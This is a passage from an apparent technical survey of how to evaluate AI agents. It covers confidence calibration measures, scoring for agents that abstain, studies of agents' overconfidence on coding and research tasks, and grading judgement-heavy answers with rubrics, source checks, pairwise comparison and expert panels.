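An AUROC computed over many runs can be high because the agent's confidence reflects task difficulty, even if it doesn't reflect how a particular run is going. Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. It states 0.9 confidence on every easy attempt and 0.1 on every hard one. AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5, because the agent states the same number for its successes and its failures. Its confidence can help a shop decide which kinds of request to hand to staff, but it can't identify which attempt at the same request went wrong.

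The position of a step has a similar effect. Failed runs often continue until they reach the step limit, so they supply most of the late steps. If confidence happens to drift downwards as a run gets longer, it will seem to predict failure. Hathidara separates these effects by changing which steps the AUROC may compare:

| Version | What it compares | What can still raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one | Difficulty, position, foresight |
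| Between tasks | Average confidence per task | Difficulty |
| Within tasks | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Position, foresight |
| Within tasks, same step | The same step number in those attempts | Foresight |

A baseline that uses only the step number shows how much position explains. In ALFWorld, an untrained model's confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.74, but ranking steps by their number alone, earliest first, gave 0.82. In the first three steps, where position has almost no predictive value, the baseline fell to 0.50 and the model's confidence to 0.69. The baseline must not use the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends and can strongly predict the outcome. In a question-answering test by Lin and colleagues, agents succeeded in 77% of the runs that finished in three steps and 13% of those that reached the limit of six.

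Pooling steps can also distort measures of calibration. In that test, one model's ECE over all steps was 0.125. This figure hid two opposite errors, since the model's average confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all steps together reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, for each step, how far confidence is above or below the success rate. They also compute margins of error by run rather than by step, because all the steps of a run share one outcome and their 954 stated confidences came from only 300 runs.

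When success is rare, a model can also get a low ECE over steps by always stating the base rate. After Hathidara's training, one model's ECE in ALFWorld fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the training method, and its Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. But only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful runs, so stating a confidence of 0.06 at every step would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.05. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the model learning this base rate, and relies on the ranking measures for evidence that it learned anything more.

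### Scores for agents that may abstain

A simple way to give credit for doubt is to award 1 point for a success, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a failure. An agent with a probability $p$ of success then expects $p-\lambda(1-p)$ from trying, so it should try only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 3 puts it at 0.75. The evaluator should announce the penalty, since the agent can't choose the right threshold without it.

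Unlike AUROC, this score depends on calibration. With a penalty of 3, the overconfident agent from the first example would attempt the six tasks it rated 0.9 and score $3-9=-6$. Its recalibrated version would abstain on all ten tasks and score 0, although both rank the tasks identically. An agent that always abstains would also score 0, so the evaluator should report coverage too.

Abstaining in the middle of a run is harder to score, because the agent may have left work half done and staff may still be able to finish it. Suppose handing the customer to a member of staff is worth 0.5 points instead of 0. With the same penalty, an agent about to make its final `return_item` call should then go ahead only if its chance of success is above 0.875. With the same chance of success, an agent that is about to read the policy could sensibly continue, since reading does no harm and it can still hand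 over afterwards. Lin and colleagues express the difference as the advantage of an intervention $i$, such as stopping or asking a person:

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{do}(i),h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h_t]$$

$U$ is the value of the result, including any harm done on the way. Stopping deserves credit if this difference is positive. One training method applies the idea by rewarding an agent for abandoning a run that would have failed and penalising it for abandoning one that would have succeeded.

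To find out what would have happened if an agent had not abstained, an evaluator can use restarts like those of Shen and colleagues, with abstention disabled. The same precaution applies when measuring calibration. If an agent stops whenever its confidence is low, the runs that reach an outcome are mostly the ones it was confident about, so its low confidence estimates are never checked against outcomes. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to disable the stopping rule during testing or correct for the missing runs.

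## What experiments show about agents' confidence

In most experiments, agents' stated confidence is far too high, and in some it barely separates successes from failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both problems before, during and after coding work.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro. Each requires a substantial change to a real program, on average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run code or tests, and it worked under one of four conditions:

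- **Before the work**, it saw only the task and the program.
- **During the work**, it saw the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- **After the work**, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct.
- **After the work, with a bug search**, it saw the same patch but had to look for faults before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
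| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before / after / bug search | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |
| ECE after / bug search | 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Brier score after / bug search | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.26 |
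| Brier score of always stating the true success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The overconfidence is too large to be due to sampling chance. After the work was done, the ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. Always forecasting the true success rate (last row) gives a better Brier score than any of these estimates.

The AUROC figures are too uncertain to rank the methods. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the 95% intervals are wide. GPT's interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. Of the seven intervals that Kaddour and colleagues give, only one lies entirely above 0.5 (Claude's bug search, at 0.51 to 0.76). *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, reduces such noise by averaging five estimates per task and comparing the average with the success rate over repeated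 attempts.

For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the estimate before the work was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewer's estimate was 82%, but the patch failed. The differences between the early and late estimates are small, though, and if timing had no effect, all three models would still differ in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

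The agents grew less confident during the runs, whether or not they went on to succeed. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average estimate of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Stopping runs when confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

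### Tests on newer models

Several studies from autumn 2026 include newer models, though the agents gave scores or verdicts instead of probabilities. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents wrote programs for the ProgramBench benchmark and predicted their scores on its hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. In a second version, where the question came in a separate turn, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points, and gave itself 86% for runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overestimated their scores on average.

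Models also still have trouble ranking correct work above wrong work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, compares how often models acting as reviewers accept each kind. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of ten models, but it accepted 77% of the wrong work and 92% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter but barely distinguished between the two, accepting 40% of the wrong work and 42% of the correct work.

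The studies on tool types and remedies used older models. The newest were GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and several studies used only small open models.

### When confidence carries information

Agents that search the web can give a much better signal at the end of a run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five open models 646 hard research questions, with eight attempts at each, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. The final score had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the runs, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60 on average, and all were still below 0.70 when the runs were 90% complete.

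They attribute the late improvement to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, agents abandoned a line of search in at least 87% of runs, 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence halfway through a run may therefore relate to a search that the agent is about to drop. From the first 70% of the run to the last step, confidence rose by 15 points in successful runs and fell by 6 in failed ones.

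On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three of the models reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end and 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through, so agents' confidence can be useful on coding work. Part of the difference may be that these agents could run commands and see the results, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read.

Confidence that ranked runs well was still poorly calibrated. In the research tasks, the average confidence at the end was 65%, about twice the success rate, and ECE was 0.34. A developer can still use the ranking. Li and colleagues restarted a run whenever the agent finished with confidence below 90%, and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than making the agent pause and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run.

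The type of tool may matter as well. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one with instructions for using a tool, and one with training in using it. They measured average confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better. These are the results in percent:

| Tool and question set | No tool | Instructions only | Trained to use the tool |
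|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 96.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical. Code also helped only modestly. The trained code agent was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers, about as confident as the same model was in its wrong factual answers without any tool.

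### Rescaling the stated number

The cheapest remedy leaves the agent alone and corrects its number afterwards. Platt scaling fits two constants, $a$ and $b$, to tasks with known outcomes:

$$\hat{c}=\sigma\left(a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without $b$. It normally pulls estimates towards 50%, so it can't correct an agent's estimates if the agent estimates a 90% chance of success and succeeds 10% of the time. Platt scaling can, because $b$ moves all the estimates up or down.

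For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates made after the work cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search cut it only to 0.30. The bug search had lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount for correct patches (11 points) as for wrong ones (12 points), and a formula can make that adjustment without a bug search. The 0.01 figure is too optimistic if Kaddour and colleagues fitted the formula to the same 100 tasks. Rescaling also doesn't improve the ranking of patches, so it wouldn't help a developer decide which ones to check.

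*Agentic Confidence Calibration* extends this approach from one number to 48 measures of the whole run. They come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They describe how these probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, their values at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic model turns the measures into a probability of success. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the version that selects the most useful measures raised AUROC from 0.66 for stated confidence to 0.75, and cut ECE from 0.12 to 0.07.

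The method needs labelled runs (the experiments include training sets of 100 to 400) and access to word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Its transfer to new tasks is uneven:

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the test's own benchmark | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the test's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
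| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

In the fourth row, the ranking carried over perfectly, but the probabilities were off by 50 points. The paper attributes this to differences between multiple-choice and open questions, but a lower success rate on the harder exam would have the same effect. Either way, a developer needs some labelled runs from the new task to set the overall level of the probabilities. The GAIA result is also weaker than its low ECE suggests, since its Brier score of 0.245 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give.

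*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* uses the model's internal activations instead. Its "action representation probe" averages the activations from the end of each action over the run, reduces them to 64 numbers and fits a logistic model. A second method measures how far the activations move between steps. The study tested three open coding models on 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks, giving nine combinations of model and language.

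One of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.84, 3 to 14 points above the 48-measure method on the same runs. ECE ranked the methods differently. On the Bash tasks with DeepSeek-Coder, a baseline using only average word probability had the lowest ECE, 0.006, even though it had learned only the success rate and its AUROC was 0.48.

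Reading activations takes almost no extra computation, but it requires labelled runs and access to the model's internals. Every probe in the comparison was fitted and tested on separate runs of the same type of task, so the results don't show whether a probe fitted on SQL tasks would work on Bash tasks. The models tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters and are much less capable than current ones.

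### Asking a second model to read the run

Unlike rescaling, a second reviewer can add new evidence about a particular run. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer searching for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the patch did fail.

Over all the tasks, the bug search lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points for wrong patches and 8 for correct ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. A useful review should lower estimates more for wrong patches, as this one did, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.09 and 0.18). The search also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. It needs no labelled data, so a developer can apply it to a new task immediately, but it left the agents overconfident by 20 to 40 points.

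On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident even when rating each other's patches, and both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. Agreement between models was not reliable either. Before starting work, all three models estimated chances of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, give the second model a memory. It works on single steps, before the agent carries them out:

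1. A critic model estimates the probability that the proposed action will advance the task.
2. When the run is over, a language model labels every step as productive or unproductive, by majority vote over five readings.
3. The program stores each step with its label, the tool's response and the critic's original estimate.
4. For a new action, the program retrieves the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones, and the critic reads them before giving its number.

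The experiments covered web, phone and command-line tasks with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next. In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the method had the best or joint best ECE, Brier score and AUROC among methods that need no training. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, ECE was 0.18 with the bank and 0.32 without it. Retrieving only productive steps raised ECE from 0.18 to 0.24, so the critic benefits from seeing failures.

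The practical gain was smaller. In a simulation on Mind2Web, a perfect reviewer corrected the three steps with the lowest confidence in each task. With the bank's estimates, 23.7% of tasks succeeded, compared with 22.8% for plainly stated confidence and 34.9% if the reviewer always picked the right steps. Only about a fifth of the steps counted as correct, so always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of about 0.16, better than the bank's 0.21 with GPT-5.4, although somebody would have to label steps to learn the rate.

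The bank starts empty and needs only completed runs, not human labels. Its advantage grew over 150 tasks as records accumulated, so it helps little at first on an unfamiliar kind of work. Using true labels instead of the model's own would have lowered ECE only slightly on Mind2Web, from 0.176 to 0.169, but more on the phone tasks, from 0.183 to 0.154.

### Training the agent to estimate its success

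Developers who can change the model itself can reward it for accurate confidence. The choice of reward matters, because a model can also become calibrated by getting worse at the task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model loses the squared error of its confidence. If its chance of being right is $p$ and it states $p$ honestly, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 points, so training only weakly rewards improvement on hard questions. Xuan and colleagues saw the result in Qwen2.5-3B, whose ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but whose accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%.

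Their alternative gives a correct answer at least 1 point and a wrong answer at most 0. With $q$ as the stated confidence,

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Honest confidence maximises this reward only if $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$, in which case the expected reward is $p+\beta p^2$, which rises with every gain in accuracy. With this reward, the model kept its accuracy on Natural Questions (45.5%) and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but it remained clearly miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.30.

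Some of the improvement transferred to SimpleQA-verified, a question set that wasn't part of the training. There, the same model's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. Like the training, that test involved factual questions and a search tool. Xuan and colleagues trained a separate agent for mathematics with code.

Hathidara trains for a harder target, the outcome of a whole run. In ALFWorld, a Qwen2.5-7B agent made six attempts at each task, and every step was labeled with the simulator's result for the whole attempt. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. A control agent rewarded for stating a number in the right format, but not for accuracy, reached 0.71. The success rate stayed at about 20%.

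The agent had mainly learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. At the first step, AUROC over all attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but AUROC among attempts at the same task stayed at chance. In TextWorld, another text-based simulator, training raised AUROC among attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara trained the agent afresh there, so the result shows that the method can work in a second environment but doesn't show that the learned skill carries over.

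In a further experiment on recorded runs from a simulated web shop, six reward formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, is an improper score. It reached 0.84, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so this result doesn't show that it is a safe choice.

Training requires the most data of the three remedies. The ALFWorld agent made about 2,900 attempts, each graded automatically, and developers would need a comparable way to grade attempts at their own tasks. Training also requires the ability to change the model's weights, so developers who rent a commercial model can only rescale its estimates or use a second reader.

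## Grading judgement-heavy answers with rubrics and expert panels

Most of the experiments on confidence used tasks with a checkable outcome, such as a patch that passes or fails hidden tests. Other tasks call for judgement, and no database holds the right answer. Suppose a customer asks the shop to take back a broken kettle on day 34, although the policy allows 30 days. The customer has just spent two weeks in hospital. Managers may make exceptions, and the agent has to recommend whether to make one here. Of ten experienced managers who read the request, six would approve it.

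### Why the answer key is missing

The recommendation depends on several questions, which lack an answer key for different reasons.

| Question | Why there is no key | What can serve as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Did the kettle have a fault when it left the warehouse? | The answer is costly to check, because an engineer would have to take the kettle apart | The result of that check, for as many cases as the evaluator can afford |
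| Will a refusal drive the customer away? | Experts disagree about a fact | The experts' probabilities, or the later outcome |
| Do four days and a hospital stay deserve goodwill? | The answer depends on values | The judgement of whoever is entitled to set the shop's policy |

If a question has a verifiable answer that is expensive to obtain, the evaluator should pay for it where possible. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the description of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems with verifiable answers. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day, but the answer can then be used to grade any number of models. GPT-6 Astra got 98% right, for less than $3 per problem. Asking a panel to vote on such answers would save money but add errors.

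When grading matters of taste, the evaluator has to decide whose taste counts. Alexandre's *Agentic Taste Modeling* describes a benchmark that tests how well agents can predict what a person would endorse, given that person's Twitter archive. A panel of experts would be no use for grading those predictions. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) includes items that pair the same two works with instructions naming different eras or circles, because which work is better may depend on the audience.

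*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a whole research community as the reference. It measures how closely a population of proposals written by language models matches the community's own work in four areas of computer science. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of matching it. A community can neglect good ideas, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a proposal is bad. But in a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to the AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that these were mostly weak directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

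### How a rubric works

A rubric splits the question "Is this a good answer?" into smaller ones that a grader can answer with yes or no:

1. Experts write the criteria, ideally before they see the answers to be graded.
2. They give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for faults.
3. A person or an LLM judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion.
4. A program adds up the points and divides by the maximum.

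Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

Here is a rubric for the kettle, applied to two recommendations. P recommends approval and Q recommends refusal.

| Criterion | Weight | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the request is four days late | +4 | Yes | Yes |
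| Notes that managers may make exceptions | +3 | Yes | No |
| Takes the hospital stay into account | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a reason for the recommendation | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Promises the customer a refund before the manager has decided | −5 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

None of these criteria rewards approval or refusal. The managers may well agree on what a competent recommendation contains even though they split on the decision. That agreement is the main reason to use rubrics for contested questions, and the writer would lose it by adding a criterion such as "recommends approval".

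Separate judgements also make a grader's mistakes easier to find and correct. They work best with concrete criteria, because two graders are more likely to agree on whether a reply mentions the hospital stay than on whether it is empathetic.

The weights are still value judgements. If the false promise cost 2 points instead of 5, P would score 0.8 and beat Q. As with other weighted sums, good marks elsewhere can make up for a serious fault, so a promise that the shop can't take back might deserve a gate. An answer can also earn points by mentioning everything in the rubric without weighing any of it.

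The alternative is one overall score, which leaves room for qualities that nobody thought to list. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to score research proposals from 1 (comparable to the output of a typical language model) to 5 (comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher). But two people can both give a 3 for different reasons, and readers can't tell that from the number alone.

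### Rubrics written by experts

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations about health. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 grades responses against them. On criteria that physicians had also applied, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.71, where random guessing would give about 0.5. Physicians often disagreed with each other as well, and in five of seven subject areas GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did.

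*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades agents on reproducing 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 requirements in total. Each rubric is a tree. A judge scores each requirement at the end of a branch 0 or 1, such as "the code implements this loss function", and each higher score is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. An agent can therefore earn partial credit without reproducing the main result. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, F1 against human graders was 0.83, and grading cost about $66 per paper.

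It is usually easier to tell whether code implements a formula than whether medical advice is suitably cautious, so the higher figure doesn't show that o3-mini is the better judge.

A rubric total also doesn't show whether the work is good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two lead its index of general capabilities. To decide whether work is usable, an evaluator has to set a threshold, preferably by grading some human work with the same rubric.

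### Checking claims against their sources

One part of a judgement-heavy answer often does have a reference: the documents it cites. A source-support check works as follows:

1. Split the answer into separate factual claims.
2. Match each claim with its citations, and fetch the cited documents.
3. Ask a person or an LLM judge whether the documents support the claim, given only their text.
4. Count the supported claims and the citations that do their job.

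$$\text{support recall}=\frac{\text{claims with full support}}{\text{claims that need a source}},\qquad \text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose the agent makes four claims about the kettle. It correctly cites the order for the delivery date and the policy for the managers' right to make exceptions. It also cites the order for the claim that the customer has shopped there for ten years, but the order doesn't show this. It gives no source for the claim that the kettle was faulty on arrival. Support recall is 2/4 and citation precision is 2/3.

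For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the output of four early AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are long out of date, but the two measures are still useful.

A supported claim can still be false if its source is wrong. An agent can also cite three accurate documents and leave out a fourth that contradicts them, and the check won't detect this unless the grader knows about the fourth. If a developer shortens the documents to save money, the judge may reject a correct claim because its evidence was cut, much as judges of tool calls did when long results were cut off.

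### Pairwise comparison

People who find it hard to say whether a recommendation deserves a 3 or a 4 can often say which of two is better. Comparison also avoids the problem of some graders being stricter than others. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons to grade tasks from 44 occupations. Experts saw a model's work next to a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. An automated grader agreed with the experts in 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other in 71%.

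Presentation order affects judgements, especially those of LLM judges. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. The usual precaution is to ask in both orders and average the results. This cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doesn't make up for information the judge failed to use. In Baig and colleagues' tests, the models most sensitive to order also tended to be the least accurate, even after averaging.

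To turn comparisons into a ranking, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

An item with strength 1 should then beat one with strength 0 in 73% of comparisons. A program finds the strengths that best fit the observed results. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* uses this model only if items in the same field have been compared with at least three others on average, because strengths estimated from sparse comparisons are unreliable. Even then, it uses the strengths for analysis and keeps the experts' majority vote on each pair as the answer key.

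An expert panel's majority preferences may not fit any single ranking. Suppose one expert cares most about importance and ranks three proposals X, Y, Z. A second puts tractability first and ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third looks for novelty and ranks them Z, X, Y. Two experts prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each majority label is accurate, but no ranking agrees with all three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels would give the proposals equal strength and hide the conflict.

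Comparison also can't show whether either item is any good. If both recommendations promise a refund the shop doesn't owe, one of them still wins.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between two raters can look high simply because both pass most answers. Cohen's κ corrects for this. Suppose a manager and an LLM judge grade the same 100 recommendations:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
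| Manager passes | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Manager fails | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 answers, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.75. If they had passed the same numbers of answers but chosen them independently, both would pass an answer with probability $0.75\times0.70$ and both would fail it with probability $0.25\times0.30$. The chance agreement $p_e$ is therefore $0.525+0.075=0.60$, and

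$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.375$$

So the two raters achieved 37.5% of the possible improvement over chance. A judge that passed every answer would agree with this manager on 75 of them, but its κ would be 0.

κ depends on how common each verdict is, which makes it hard to compare across tests. Take two raters who agree on 90 of 100 answers and split the other ten evenly. If each passes half of the answers, κ is 0.80. If each passes 90 of them, κ is only 0.44. It helps to publish the whole table, since anyone can calculate κ from it. A high κ also doesn't show that the raters are right, because two judges built on the same model may share the same mistakes.

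### What a majority label does to confidence

Evaluators often reduce a panel's votes to one label. Six of the ten managers would approve the kettle return, so the label is "approve" and the outcome $Y$ is 1. One agent gives approval a probability of 0.6, exactly the share of the votes. Another gives it 0.95. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, ranks them in opposite orders depending on the reference:

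| Forecast | Against the majority label | Against the ten individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$ | $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$ |
| 0.95 | $(0.95-1)^2=0.0025$ | $0.6\times0.05^2+0.4\times0.95^2=0.3625$ |

Lower scores are better, so grading against the majority label favours the agent that ignores the four dissenters. Training agents on such labels would teach them to sound certain about questions that divide experts.

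The Brier score is proper for both references, but the best forecast against the individual votes is the probability that a manager approves, while the best forecast against the label is the probability that a majority does. If 60% of all managers would approve, a majority of a random panel of nine would do so with a probability of about 0.73, and a majority of 101 with a probability of about 0.98. Enlarging the panel would push the best forecast of the label towards certainty even though the managers' opinions haven't changed.

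Scoring forecasts against individual votes requires many votes in total. If six of ten managers approve, support among managers generally could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so one such case can't separate a forecast of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Over hundreds of cases the noise averages out, so even two or three votes per case are useful.

A more basic objection is that a split panel measures disagreement, not the chance that a statement is true. Suppose six of the ten managers vote that the kettle was faulty on arrival. An agent that had found a recall notice for that batch could reasonably be 95% sure of a fault, and scoring it against the 60% vote would penalise it for knowing more than the panel. A unanimous panel can also be unsure. If all ten managers think a fault is 60% likely, all ten will vote yes, and a forecast of 0.6 will look underconfident.

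The objection is right about questions of fact, and asking experts for probabilities instead of votes only partly answers it. Asking for probabilities would recover the 60% in the unanimous case, but the experts' probabilities can be wrong too. The objection is much weaker when the question is about the panel's own judgement. If the shop wants to know what share of its managers would make this exception, the share of votes estimates that. An agent should therefore make clear whether its 0.6 refers to the managers' judgement or to the facts about the kettle, and the evaluator should grade it against the matching reference.

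### TASTE: choosing between safety proposals

Judging plans for AI safety research involves differences in values and facts that nobody can check yet. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure whether models make the same choices as researchers. They took 93 proposals by full-time researchers, had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them, and wrote more questions themselves. They used the same model to generate 135 new proposals for the final 45 questions.

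Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores, and stated their confidence. They had about ten minutes per proposal in total.

The table shows how often, in percent, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

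| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. Only the judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards were clearly better than chance, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept those judgements, required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Each answer in the key is one confident researcher's preference rather than a majority vote.

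They estimate that other researchers agree with the key 77% of the time, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.54 if chance agreement is 50%. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures cover only clear cases that survived the filters, so they are a poor guide to agreement on proposals in general, where the table suggests researchers hardly agree.

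In recordings of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% arose because they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In a further 32%, one researcher had misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%), or both found the text confusing (6%). Researchers can correct misreadings by talking, but they can't find out that way whether an untested technique will work.

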